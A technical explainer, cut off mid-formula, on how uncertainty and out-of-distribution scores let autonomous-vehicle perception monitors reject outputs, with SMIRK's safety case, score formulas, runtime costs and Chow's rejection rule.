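# Using uncertainty and anomaly scores as rejection criteria in safety arguments for autonomous systems

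## What does it mean to reject an output, and where does rejection enter a safety argument?

In machine learning, rejection means declining to use a model's output for a particular input. Autonomous cars, drones and robots depend on learned perception models, which are trained on large sets of examples to turn camera images or other sensor data into a description of the surroundings. These models are sometimes wrong, so engineers can add a second program that computes a score for each input. The score should rise as the output becomes less trustworthy or the input less familiar. When it passes a set threshold, the system discards the output and does something safer. A developer who wants to count this as a safety measure has to show that it works, which is difficult.

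An example from *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), shows why such a score is useful. A dog crosses the road in front of a car whose network was trained on Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes in which each pixel carries a label from a fixed list. Dogs are not among the classes the network learns, so it gives the dog's pixels some other label. If that label is "person", the car brakes and nobody comes to harm, but if it is "road", the car may drive on.

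A network is often confident even when an input belongs to none of its classes. The softmax, usually the last step of a classifier, converts the raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one across the listed classes, leaving no share for "none of these". *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020), from the car supplier Bosch, reports that standard networks tend to be overconfident even close to their training data. Far from that data, a common type of network can produce arbitrarily high probabilities.

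Models with a fixed list of labels, called closed-set models, have the same problem with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) mention construction material and fallen cargo, which a closed-set lidar model must assign to a known class. They drove a car fitted with sensors through 52 scenes, in clear weather, cloud, rain and snow and at night. In 33 of the scenes, the road or its edge held objects missing from the training labels, such as ladders, office chairs and shopping carts.

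### From the sensor to the brakes

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides an autonomous system's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. In the dog example, the camera records an image, and the perception model turns the pixels into labelled regions. A planner then predicts what the labelled things will do and chooses a course, and low-level controllers steer and brake to follow it. An error in understanding affects every later stage. If the perception model labels the dog as road, a planner that works correctly will still plan as if the dog were not there.

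A monitor is a component that checks the system during operation and triggers a corrective action when something looks unsafe. Monitors are much older than learned perception, and the traditional kind checks the system's decisions but assumes its perception is correct. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not run into people. Its monitor compares the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, as measured by a laser, and needs no machine learning. This method fails for a car's emergency brake. A simple laser reading doesn't distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it should slow a little, and a car that stopped for everything would be of little use. Raw pixel values don't help either, because no rule about them expresses "avoid a collision". The monitor therefore has to check the perception model's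 input, internal activity or output.

For each input, the monitor computes the score and rejects the output if the score is above the threshold. The fallback then takes over. Willers and colleagues list some fallbacks that reliable confidence information would make possible: giving more weight to a parallel sensor, starting an emergency manoeuvre, or handing over to the driver. Ferreira and colleagues add that when an object is of an unknown kind, the fallback shouldn't depend on getting a better label from the model, because the model can't produce one. The monitor can also attach a novelty flag, whether or not it rejected the output, to mark the input as unlike the development data so that engineers can study it later.

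SMIRK, an open-source emergency brake for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator, has every one of these parts except the flag. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe the sequence:

1. The radar detects an object, and the software estimates the time to collision. Below four seconds, it passes the latest camera image to a pedestrian detector.
2. If the detector finds a pedestrian, the image goes on to an anomaly detector, a second network that compresses the image and tries to rebuild it. The score is the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image. A network of this type rebuilds familiar images well and strange ones badly.
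3. If the score is above 0.004, the system treats the image as unlike the training data and rejects the detection.
4. If the detection survives, a set of simple rules checks it for plausibility (pedestrians do not fly), and the car brakes at full power.

Rejection in SMIRK therefore means that the car does *not* brake. The system assists a human driver, who remains in charge, and the monitor is meant to stop the car from braking hard for a traffic cone. But if a real pedestrian looks odd enough to push the anomaly score over 0.004, the car does not brake for them either. SMIRK also follows the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so one mistaken rejection lasts for the rest of the encounter. The anomaly detector runs only after the pedestrian detector has reported somebody, so it cannot correct for a pedestrian who was missed altogether.

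Whether rejecting an output improves safety depends on what the fallback is and which errors reach the monitor, and no scoring formula determines either of these.

### Hazards, requirements and the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It has a top claim, an argument that breaks this claim into smaller ones, evidence such as test results for the smallest claims, and assumptions under which the argument holds. Hodge and colleagues stress that somebody must approve the case before deployment and that developers must maintain it for as long as the system operates.

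The safety argument for a learned component starts from the hazards of the whole vehicle. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues began with the requirement that the car brake automatically if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. They then identified two hazards in a workshop. The first is that the car misses a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, though the driver can still brake. The second is that the car brakes for something that isn't a pedestrian (a "ghost"), which can also be fatal and which the driver has almost no chance to counteract.

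Each hazard led to a requirement on the pedestrian recognition component. To address missed pedestrians, the component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the time to collision is under four seconds. To address ghost braking, it must reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data. Rejection enters the safety argument through this second requirement. The argument then depends on the anomaly score, so the score needs its own evidence, just as the detector does.

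Requirements also need numerical targets. Borg and colleagues allow the component to miss at most 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres. Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying the monitor's false alarm rate at a given detection rate, since a developer can do very little with an instruction to build "a robust OOD detector".

SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing the safety of machine learning components. It comprises 34 separate documents and data sets, even though it covers only a car driving on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The evidence for rejection is thinner. The team generated 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians but only 100 with objects that should not trigger the brake, and those objects were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders.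 The team reports as a lesson that synthetic data from a simulator particularly limits the validity of the negative examples. Rejecting these shapes in simulation is little evidence that the monitor would reject a deer.

### Why testing before release leaves gaps

If developers could test every situation in advance, they could repair every error and would not need a monitor. SMIRK's test plan shows how quickly exhaustive testing becomes impractical. Borg and colleagues varied six factors, far fewer than vary on real roads: the pedestrian's starting point, distance, appearance, speed and crossing angle, and the car's speed. With only three to six coarse values for each, there were 2,430 combinations. They ran 25, chosen so that every pair of values occurred together at least once, and then ran slightly randomised copies.

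Willers and colleagues point to several further difficulties. There are a great many very rare situations, and meeting them by chance would take an impractical amount of driving. Developers can stage some of them, but the usual statistics for predicting performance in the field assume that situations appear in the test set as often as they do on the road, and a deliberately assembled set violates that assumption. People also pick rare cases by their meaning, such as a child behind a parked van, while a network responds to patterns in the data, so a scene that looks ordinary to a person may be rare for the network. The world also changes after the training data is complete, for example when manufacturers release vehicles with new shapes.

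Recent recalls show the gap in a large commercial fleet. The robotaxi company Waymo filed two in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerned what the company called unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. Waymo changed its software on November 6, but a few days later three more cars drove into coned-off lanes. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* covers an earlier recall over cars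 that had passed ramp-closure signs.

The official wording that Wilkins quotes, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid", suggests that perception contributed, but the accounts don't establish which stage failed or whether any monitor computed a score. A score also might not have helped. Cones and freeway lanes are both familiar, so a score designed to detect strange objects could well have stayed low, even though the position of the cones relative to the lane is what matters.

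### Inside the domain, outside the data

The operational design domain (ODD) is a written specification of the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as roads, weather and speeds. Developers make their safety claims for these conditions. SMIRK's empty country road is one example. Being within the ODD is different from being in-distribution, which means coming from the same distribution as the training data. Inputs that don't come from that distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

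The two boundaries do not coincide, and Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside its ODD. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images lies inside the ODD, but the training data barely covers it. A sign can also be present in the data and still go unlearned because of the settings that the engineers chose for training. Hodge and colleagues count this last sign as OOD with respect to the model. On the stricter definition it is an in-distribution input that the model gets wrong, and a score that measures only distance from the training data would have no reason to rise. (The set of inputs that a particular model does handle acceptably is its model scope, which is different again.)

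An out-of-distribution (OOD) input can be harmless. For example, a car can pass an unfamiliar sculpture on the pavement without trouble. But the safety case assumed familiar conditions, so its guarantee no longer applies.

Uncertainty about an output can have two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. If motion blur has wiped out the digits on a speed sign, for example, no model can recover them from that image. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, such as a sign design missing from its training data. More training images would fix the second problem but not the first. A monitor may also need to treat the two differently, because a frame taken a moment later may well be free of blur, but it won't make an unknown sign any more familiar to the model.

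### Fog and dogs

Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways, which *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats as independent axes. Semantic shift means the input belongs to a new category, while covariate shift means the category is familiar but its appearance has changed. For a perception system that has learned to recognise cars by day, a bicycle is a semantic shift and a car at night is a covariate shift.

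Hodge and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in *p*(*x*), the distribution of inputs, while *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability that each label is correct given the input, stays the same. Fog, for example, changes which images arrive, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian". In semantic shift, the labels change, for example because a class appears that was not in the training data. Ferreira and colleagues use different terms. They call an object of unknown kind a "novelty" and keep "semantic shift" for odd-looking members of known classes, such as an overturned truck.

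The two kinds of shift correspond only roughly to the two kinds of uncertainty. Hodge and colleagues pair semantic shift with epistemic uncertainty and covariate shift with aleatoric uncertainty, but covariate shift can cause both. Dense fog destroys information, so the uncertainty it causes is partly aleatoric. A network trained only on summer roads is also uncertain in light snow, where a person can see well. That uncertainty is epistemic, because it comes from a lack of training data and would shrink if winter data were added.

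Both shifts cause serious problems. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a detector trained on daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving footage, performed much worse at night. A score that works for one shift may also not work for the other. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) examined two methods that easily picked out unknown objects (a bear and a frisbee) but struggled with changes that affect the whole image, such as weather or a different sensor. This makes some sense, since the methods were designed to find small, compact anomalies.

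Real scenes can combine unknown objects with unfamiliar places. In the recordings of Yan and colleagues, the scenes with unknown objects also came from different places than the training scenes. In those scenes, the best model's accuracy on known classes, measured by how well predicted and true regions overlap, fell from 58 percent to 41 percent. With its anomaly threshold set to catch 95 percent of the points on unknown objects, the model also falsely flagged about a third of the points on known classes, which is too many for any car to reject on that basis and still make progress.

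### Rejecting now and flagging for later

A score can trigger a rejection, which protects people near the car in the next few seconds. It can also raise a novelty flag, which helps engineers weeks later. Developers often want one score to do both, though the two uses differ in almost every practical way.

A rejection has to happen while the car is moving. Computation time need not be an obstacle, since the simple scores that Yan and colleagues tested added at most a quarter of a millisecond per frame. But a needless rejection may stop a car in traffic, and a missed one may let it hit something. A flag, by contrast, can wait for a person to review it, and a needless flag wastes a few minutes of that person's time. It would therefore be reasonable to set a much lower threshold for flagging than for rejection.

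An input can also call for only a flag or only a rejection. A newly released car with an unusual body deserves a flag even if the model correctly labels it as a car, but rejecting that output would gain nothing. An image with motion blur may deserve rejection, but engineers already know about motion blur and would learn little from another example.

Hodge and colleagues describe how engineers examine flagged novel scenarios after the event, work out where they came from and may add them to the training data. Adding them means going back to the specification and revising the ODD and the safety argument. In the dog example, a rejection would make the car slow down, while a flag might lead engineers to add dogs to the next model's label list. Flags and scores collected over months can also reveal changes too gradual to stand out in any single image. Hodge and colleagues give the example of plants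 growing around an agricultural robot, where each day's images look much like the previous day's.

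## How are the scores computed?

An image classifier's hidden layers turn the pixels into a long list of numbers, called features, that describe what is in the image. The last layer turns the features into one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A monitor can compute its score from the pixels, the features or the logits. It can also run the model several times with small random changes and measure how much the outputs vary.

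Published scores differ in sign. Many papers define a score that is high for familiar inputs, and inputs that score below a threshold are rejected. Negating such a score makes it rise as trust falls and changes nothing else. The threshold is usually set from familiar data alone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes the common practice of setting it so that about 95 percent of in-distribution (familiar) images pass.

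### Scores from the output

The simplest score is one minus the largest softmax probability:

*s*(*x*) = 1 − max *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* = exp(*fᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*fⱼ*)

Here *fᵢ* is the logit for class *i*. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline for detecting both wrong outputs and unfamiliar inputs. It also warned that this probability is misleading in isolation. Inputs with lower maxima tend to be misclassified or unfamiliar more often, but a maximum of 0.9 doesn't mean that the model is right nine times in ten.

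Entropy uses all the probabilities and not only the largest:

*H*(*p*) = −Σᵢ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

The entropy of a classifier's output is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. The outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same maximum probability, but their entropies are 0.97 and 1.37 bits.

Both scores work poorly when a model has many similar classes. Suppose a network gives two breeds of dog a logit of 14 each and a third class a logit of 0. The largest probability is only about 0.5, although the image is plainly a dog. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, therefore use the negative of the largest logit, −max *fᵢ*, because the largest logit doesn't fall when a second class also fits. They compared this score with the softmax score by AUROC, the chance that a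 random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the difference was negligible (90.2 percent for the maximum logit and 90.1 for the softmax). On Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, the maximum logit reached 85.8 percent and the softmax 76.0.

The energy score combines all the logits:

*E*(*x*) = −*T* log Σᵢ exp(*fᵢ*/*T*)

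*T* is a constant called the temperature, often set to 1. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed replacing the softmax score with energy. A higher energy means a less familiar input.

Two images can have the same largest softmax probability but different energies. For example, a three-class model might output the logits (4, 1, 0) for image A and (14, 11, 10) for image B. For image A, the exponentials are about 54.60, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 58.32. The largest probability is 54.60/58.32, or about 0.936, and the energy is −log 58.32, or about −4.07. Each logit for image B is 10 higher, which multiplies every exponential by the same factor. This factor cancels in the softmax, so the largest probability is again 0.936, but it remains in the energy, which drops to about −14.07. An energy threshold of −10 would therefore reject A and accept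 B, while no softmax threshold can separate them.

Liu and colleagues found a real pair like this. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a maximum probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, which belongs to none of its classes. The two images had energies of −11.19 and −7.11, respectively.

Liu and colleagues argue that familiar images have low energy because training pushes down the energy of the training data. The argument has a gap, since adding a constant to every logit changes the energy but not the training loss. The loss alone therefore doesn't determine the energy level, and a developer has to check on data that familiar images do get low energy. Liu and colleagues also describe a version that closes the gap by training the model further with a large set of unrelated images and penalizing it whenever a familiar image's energy is too high or an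 unrelated image's energy is too low.

Dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax can also correct the probabilities. For logits (4, 1, 0), a temperature of 2 lowers the largest probability from 0.936 to 0.736 without changing which class comes first. Engineers choose the temperature on held-out data so that stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that this correction works for in-distribution data but doesn't by itself give a model a way to detect what it hasn't learned.

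### Scores from repeated runs

One set of probabilities cannot show whether an even split comes from an ambiguous image or from a lack of training data. Sampling methods therefore produce several sets for the same image and compare them.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that it amounts to approximate Bayesian inference, which gives the network's weights a probability distribution instead of fixed values. The monitor leaves dropout on during operation and runs the same image through the network many times, with different units off each time. A deep ensemble, the approach of *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), consists of several networks, commonly five, that engineers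 train separately from different random starting weights.

With *M* members, where *pₘ* is the output of member *m* and *p̄* is the average output, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

*H*(*p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σₘ *H*(*pₘ*) + *I*

The left side is the predictive entropy. The average of the members' entropies, called the expected entropy, represents aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder *I* is the mutual information and represents epistemic uncertainty. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) defines it as how much knowing the weights would reduce the entropy. If all members give the same output, knowing which one produced it does not reduce the entropy, so *I* is zero.

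The following pairs of two-class outputs all have the average (0.5, 0.5), with entropies in bits:

| Outputs of the two members | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95) | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

A monitor that uses only predictive entropy cannot distinguish the three rows. Mutual information separates the top row, where the predictions are confident but disagree, from the middle row, where they are all uncertain. An unknown sign design could cause the first pattern, and motion blur could cause the second.

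In the bottom row, the members prefer different classes, yet the mutual information is almost zero because neither has a strong preference. This illustrates a known criticism, reported by Gillis and Trappenberg, that mutual information can underestimate epistemic uncertainty when members give spread-out but distinct outputs. One alternative compares the members pair by pair using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. This measure has no upper limit, and a single member that gives some class almost no probability can dominate the result. The related Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded but less sensitive. The number of pairwise comparisons also grows with the square of *M*. Variance gating, which needs less computation, adjusts the members' probabilities by how much they vary, but Gillis and Trappenberg say that nobody has yet benchmarked it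 against the older measures under distribution shift.

For a continuous quantity such as distance, variances replace entropies. The total variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. Suppose two members estimate a pedestrian's distance as 20 and 30 metres, each with a variance of 1 square metre. The total is 26, of which 25 is epistemic. If both had estimated 25 metres with a variance of 26, the total would be the same, but all of it would be aleatoric. A planner could reasonably leave the same margin in both cases, but more training data would help only where the members disagree.

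All these formulas depend on ensemble members that really differ. Networks with different starting weights tend to reach different solutions, while dropout variants stay close to one solution, so they tend to disagree too little on inputs far from the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg describe an attempt to save memory by having the members share most of their weights, which made them so alike that they behaved almost like a single model. They still treat deep ensembles as the standard of quality, although the ensembles' advantage shrinks once engineers calibrate the individual networks.

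Other methods try to get the same information from a single run. A network can output the parameters *α₁*, …, *α_K* of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities for *K* classes. The probability of class *i* is *αᵢ* divided by the sum of all the parameters. This sum, called the strength, indicates how much evidence supports the answer. The parameters (1, 1) and (100, 100) both give each class a probability of 0.5, but their strengths are 2 and 200. Hammam (2026), in *Uncertainty Modelling and Out-of-Domain Identification for Object Detection in Automated Driving*, uses the strength to identify unknown objects in images from a car's front camera. Henne, Gansloser and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, describe another single-run method, which treats injected noise as a measurement error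 and calculates how it spreads through the network's layers. They report results comparable to Monte Carlo dropout.

### Scores from the features

Feature scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. They usually use the layer just before the logits.

The Mahalanobis distance starts from the average feature vector *μ* of each class and a matrix *C* that describes how features vary around these averages. For an input with features *z*, the score is the smallest value, over all classes, of

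(*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

The matrix divides the squared displacement in each direction by the variance of the training features in that direction. Where the features have a standard deviation of 1, a displacement of 0.5 contributes 0.25 to the score. Where the standard deviation is 0.1, the same displacement contributes 25. The original method, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), computes this score at several layers and takes a weighted sum. It also shifts the input slightly towards the nearest class before measuring, which requires a gradient calculation and another run of the network.

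The formula assumes that each class forms a roughly bell-shaped cloud. Sun and colleagues tested this assumption statistically, and it failed. Their score is the distance from *z* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the training features, so it needs no assumption about shape. They chose *k* = 1,000 for ImageNet, a standard collection of about a million images in a thousand classes. With a random 1 percent of the images, *k* = 10 worked about as well.

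Sun and colleagues scale every feature vector to length one before measuring distances. Familiar images tend to produce longer vectors, so without scaling, the distances between them can be large even when the vectors point the same way. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, scaling lowered the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor wrongly accepted by 61 percentage points.

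Box abstraction replaces the distance with a yes-or-no check. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) run the training data through the trained network and record the values of each neuron in a chosen layer for the correctly classified examples of each class. Each class gets a box, whose sides run from the smallest to the largest recorded value of each neuron. In their worked example with two neurons, one class produces the vectors (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.3), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.3) and (0, 0.39), so its box runs from 0 to 0.04 for one neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the other. If the network assigns a new input to this class, the monitor accepts the vector (0.03, 0.35), which is inside the box, and rejects (0.2, 0.35), which is outside it.

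A single box can contain a lot of empty space, so Henzinger and colleagues usually group the training vectors into clusters and draw one box around each. A developer can enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms, and the amount of enlargement serves as the threshold. By construction, the monitor never rejects an input that was used to build its boxes. This guarantee does not cover new inputs, and the monitor will accept an unfamiliar object if its features fall inside the right box.

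Any feature score also depends on what the network learned to represent. If the network maps two very different images to the same features, no distance formula can distinguish them. Some methods therefore constrain training so that inputs that are far apart keep different features. Gillis and Trappenberg rate the best of these methods close to deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs, with only a single run. However, engineers can't add these methods to a model that has already been trained.

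### Scores from the input

An input score doesn't use the perception model. The simplest use image statistics. If *b* is the average brightness of an image, and *m* and *d* are the mean and standard deviation of brightness in the training set, then |*b* − *m*|/*d* is a usable score. With a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 20, a night image with brightness 40 scores 4. Similar statistics can measure blur or camera noise, and engineers have used image processing to find water drops in driving images. Ferreira and colleagues consider these methods good at catching sensor faults and changes in light or weather, but not at recognising a new kind of object.

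SMIRK's anomaly detector is an autoencoder, and its score is the reconstruction error over all *N* pixel values:

*s*(*x*) = (1/*N*) Σⱼ (*xⱼ* − *x̂ⱼ*)²

Here *x̂* is the rebuilt image. Reconstruction works well when normal images look similar, as with brain scans or pictures of a factory product. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that street scenes vary far more in layout and lighting, so the approach suits them less. Ferreira and colleagues note that an autoencoder may also generalise differently from the perception model. It may then accurately rebuild an image that the model gets wrong.

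Density models estimate how probable an image is under the training distribution, and the score is −log *p*(*x*). One type, the normalising flow, consists of reversible steps that turn an image into a simple random vector *u* with a known density. It can therefore calculate

log *p*(*x*) = log *p*(*u*) + log |det(∂*u*/∂*x*)|

where the last term corrects for how much the steps stretch or compress space. This looks like the most direct way to ask whether an input is unusual, although such models sometimes give unfamiliar images a higher probability than familiar ones.

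Input scores don't depend on the perception model, so a separate team can develop them and keep them when the model changes. Ferreira and colleagues think they work best when the ODD is clearly defined and the model is reliable throughout it. An input score does not show where the model is weak inside the ODD.

### Running cost

Computing time decides which of these scores a vehicle can use for rejection. The requirements differ most in how many extra network runs each image needs:

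| Score | Preparation | Extra work per image | Extra storage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax, entropy, maximum logit, energy | None | A few operations per class | None |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None, if the network already uses dropout | One full run per sample | None |
| Deep ensemble of *M* networks | Training of *M* − 1 more networks | *M* − 1 more runs | *M* − 1 more networks |
| Dirichlet strength | Training with a different output layer | Almost none | Almost none |
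| Mahalanobis distance | One run over the training data | A matrix calculation per class | One average per class and one matrix |
| Nearest neighbour | One run over the training data | A search through stored features | A feature vector per stored image |
| Boxes | One run over the training data, plus clustering | Up to two comparisons per neuron and box | Two numbers per neuron and box |
| Autoencoder or density model | Training of a second network | At least one run of that network | The second network |
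| Brightness | An average over the training images | One pass over the pixels | Two numbers |

Sun and colleagues timed several scores on the same ImageNet classifier. The softmax and energy scores took 7.04 milliseconds per image, nearly all of which must be the time to run the network itself. Their nearest-neighbour score took 10.31 milliseconds with the full training set and 7.04 with 1 percent of it. The Mahalanobis distance took 35.83 milliseconds, which is longer than the roughly 33 milliseconds available for each frame from a camera that delivers 30 frames a second.

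By the same measure, five ensemble members run one after another would take about 35 milliseconds, and twenty dropout runs would take about 140. Parallel hardware shortens these times, but a car's computer also runs other tasks and processes larger images than those in the test. Engineers can save time by using dropout only in the last layer, so that the rest of the network runs once. Gillis and Trappenberg report that this recovers only part of the benefit.

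Memory can also be a constraint. A million ImageNet feature vectors with 2,048 numbers each take about 8 gigabytes at four bytes per number, whereas the 1 percent sample takes about 80 megabytes. Boxes need far less memory because the amount depends on the number of neurons and boxes, not on the amount of training data.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that provably accurate uncertainty estimates are infeasible in real time, and that the approximations are either too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical systems. Newer single-run methods are faster, so reliability is now the harder of the two problems.

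### What counts as one sample

The formulas assume that one input produces one output. A classifier that assigns one label to a whole image works this way, but a car's perception system usually doesn't. An object detector draws boxes around an unknown number of objects and gives each a label and a confidence value. A segmentation model labels every pixel. Both run on a stream of frames. Calculating the share of outputs a monitor rejects therefore requires first defining what counts as one output.

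A detector produces many candidate boxes and removes most of them with a confidence threshold, as *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) describes. A monitor can score each remaining box and reject one drawn around a shadow. But it can't catch a missed pedestrian, which is the hazard most likely to be fatal in SMIRK's analysis, because there is no box to score. Lowering the confidence threshold may bring back a weak candidate, but *TRIM* (2026), a study of monitoring for lidar detectors, points out that a missed object may leave no candidate at all.

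*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) explains that true negatives are not a valid measure in detection, since a detector could place any number of boxes where there is no pedestrian. The usual false alarm rate, which divides false alarms by all the cases in which nothing was there, therefore can't be computed for boxes. Developers can instead count false alarms per frame or per hour of driving.

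A box's confidence value doesn't cover its position or size. *UTrack* (2024) estimates their uncertainty from the overlapping candidate boxes that a detector normally discards as duplicates. If the edges of these candidates vary widely, the location is uncertain. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, then uses the variance to give the uncertain box less weight. The detector has already produced the candidates, so the calculation needs no extra network run.

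Scoring whole frames can account for missed objects. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies aircraft landing by camera, counts the model as wrong on an image if any box is false or any object has no box. This rule is sensible when the only object of interest is a runway. On a street with twenty people, however, it counts a detector as wrong on the whole frame whether it finds nineteen of them or none. If the detector found nineteen, rejecting the frame also discards those correct detections.

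In segmentation, every pixel has its own logits, so any output score produces a map of suspicious regions. This helps with small hazards, which a score for the whole image can easily miss. Hendrycks and colleagues report that anomalies occupy an average of 0.11 percent of the image in one driving collection and 0.83 percent in another. But a single pixel isn't a useful unit for a decision, because a false alarm rate of 5 percent marks 100,000 pixels in a two-million-pixel image of an ordinary scene. Someone has to choose how to combine pixel scores into a score for an object, and the choice affects the result. Hammam evaluates the Dirichlet scores for both pixels and whole objects.

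The last option is to score a window of time. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a stopped car ahead. The tracking software loses the car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. A single missed frame is harmless in this scenario, so a monitor that counts every missed frame as a failure would raise many needless alarms. Runs of misses are also much more likely than they would be if misses were independent, because consecutive frames share the same glare or the same odd-looking vehicle. With independent misses, a detector that misses one frame in ten would have a one-in-a-billion chance of missing nine in a row. Waiting for a full window also uses up some of the time the car needs to react.

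### Scores in perception work of 2025 and 2026

Recent perception research still uses all four families, including some of the oldest formulas. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticise the whole approach but report that the maximum softmax probability is still highly competitive on standard tests. Output scores are also still the easiest to compute in real time.

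Work on missed objects has moved towards the detector's hidden layers, which contain information about the whole scene, even where the detector draws no box. *TRIM* monitors statistics of these layers' activations over time. It cites earlier findings that the first layers of a lidar detector are more informative for this purpose than the last ones, because their finer spatial resolution suits sparse lidar points. Another approach looks for disagreement between several sensors or detectors, but *TRIM* notes that adding sensors only for monitoring is not always worth the cost in a production vehicle.

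Hammam defines real time strictly, as no additional computing during operation. This rules out running a network several times or adding a second one. Dirichlet outputs can meet this standard because the network produces them in place of its usual probabilities. However, the network must be retrained, which may be impossible for a developer who buys a finished perception model.

A newer kind of score uses vision-language models, which learn from captioned images to represent pictures and phrases as vectors that can be compared directly. A monitor can write a phrase for each known class, such as "a photo of a pedestrian", and compute the cosine similarity *cᵢ* between the image and phrase *i*. It then applies the softmax to the values *cᵢ*/*T*, and the score is again one minus the maximum. Engineers can add a class by adding a phrase, without retraining the model. Since the vector normally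 describes a whole image, a driving monitor has to crop out regions first, and it can crop only regions that another component has already located.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) uses such outside knowledge to predict when the detector has missed a person. It draws on foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad data, and learns from labels that state whether the detector missed someone. It aims to catch failures in which the detector's own features look normal but don't match the meaning of the scene. Unlike purely distance-based scores, this type of monitor needs examples of past misses for training, and a vehicle may not have enough spare computing power to run a second, large model on every frame. The monitor could still score a sample of frames for novelty flags, which aren't needed immediately.

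## How does rejection change the risk, and what does it cost?

Suppose a perception model processes 100,000 camera frames and gets 2,000 of them wrong. A monitor rejects 80 percent of the frames that the model got wrong, but also 5 percent of those it got right. In total it rejects 6,500 frames, 4,900 of them needlessly. The model is wrong on 400 of the 93,500 frames that the monitor accepts.

At 30 frames a second, 100,000 frames are a little under an hour of driving. The monitor removes four-fifths of the errors, but a wrong output still gets through about every eight seconds on average. The monitor also needlessly rejects an output about one and a half times a second. In practice, both would come in bursts. Whether this is better than having no monitor depends on how harmful accepted errors and rejections are.

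### Chow's rule

The classic answer comes from C. K. Chow's work on character recognition. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* credits him with deriving the optimal rule in 1957 and, in 1970, the relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.<br>

Chow's rule is to reject an output when the expected cost of accepting it exceeds the cost of rejecting it. If a wrong output costs *C*, a correct one costs nothing and a rejection costs *c*, the monitor should reject input *x* when

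*P*(wrong | *x*) > *c*/*C*

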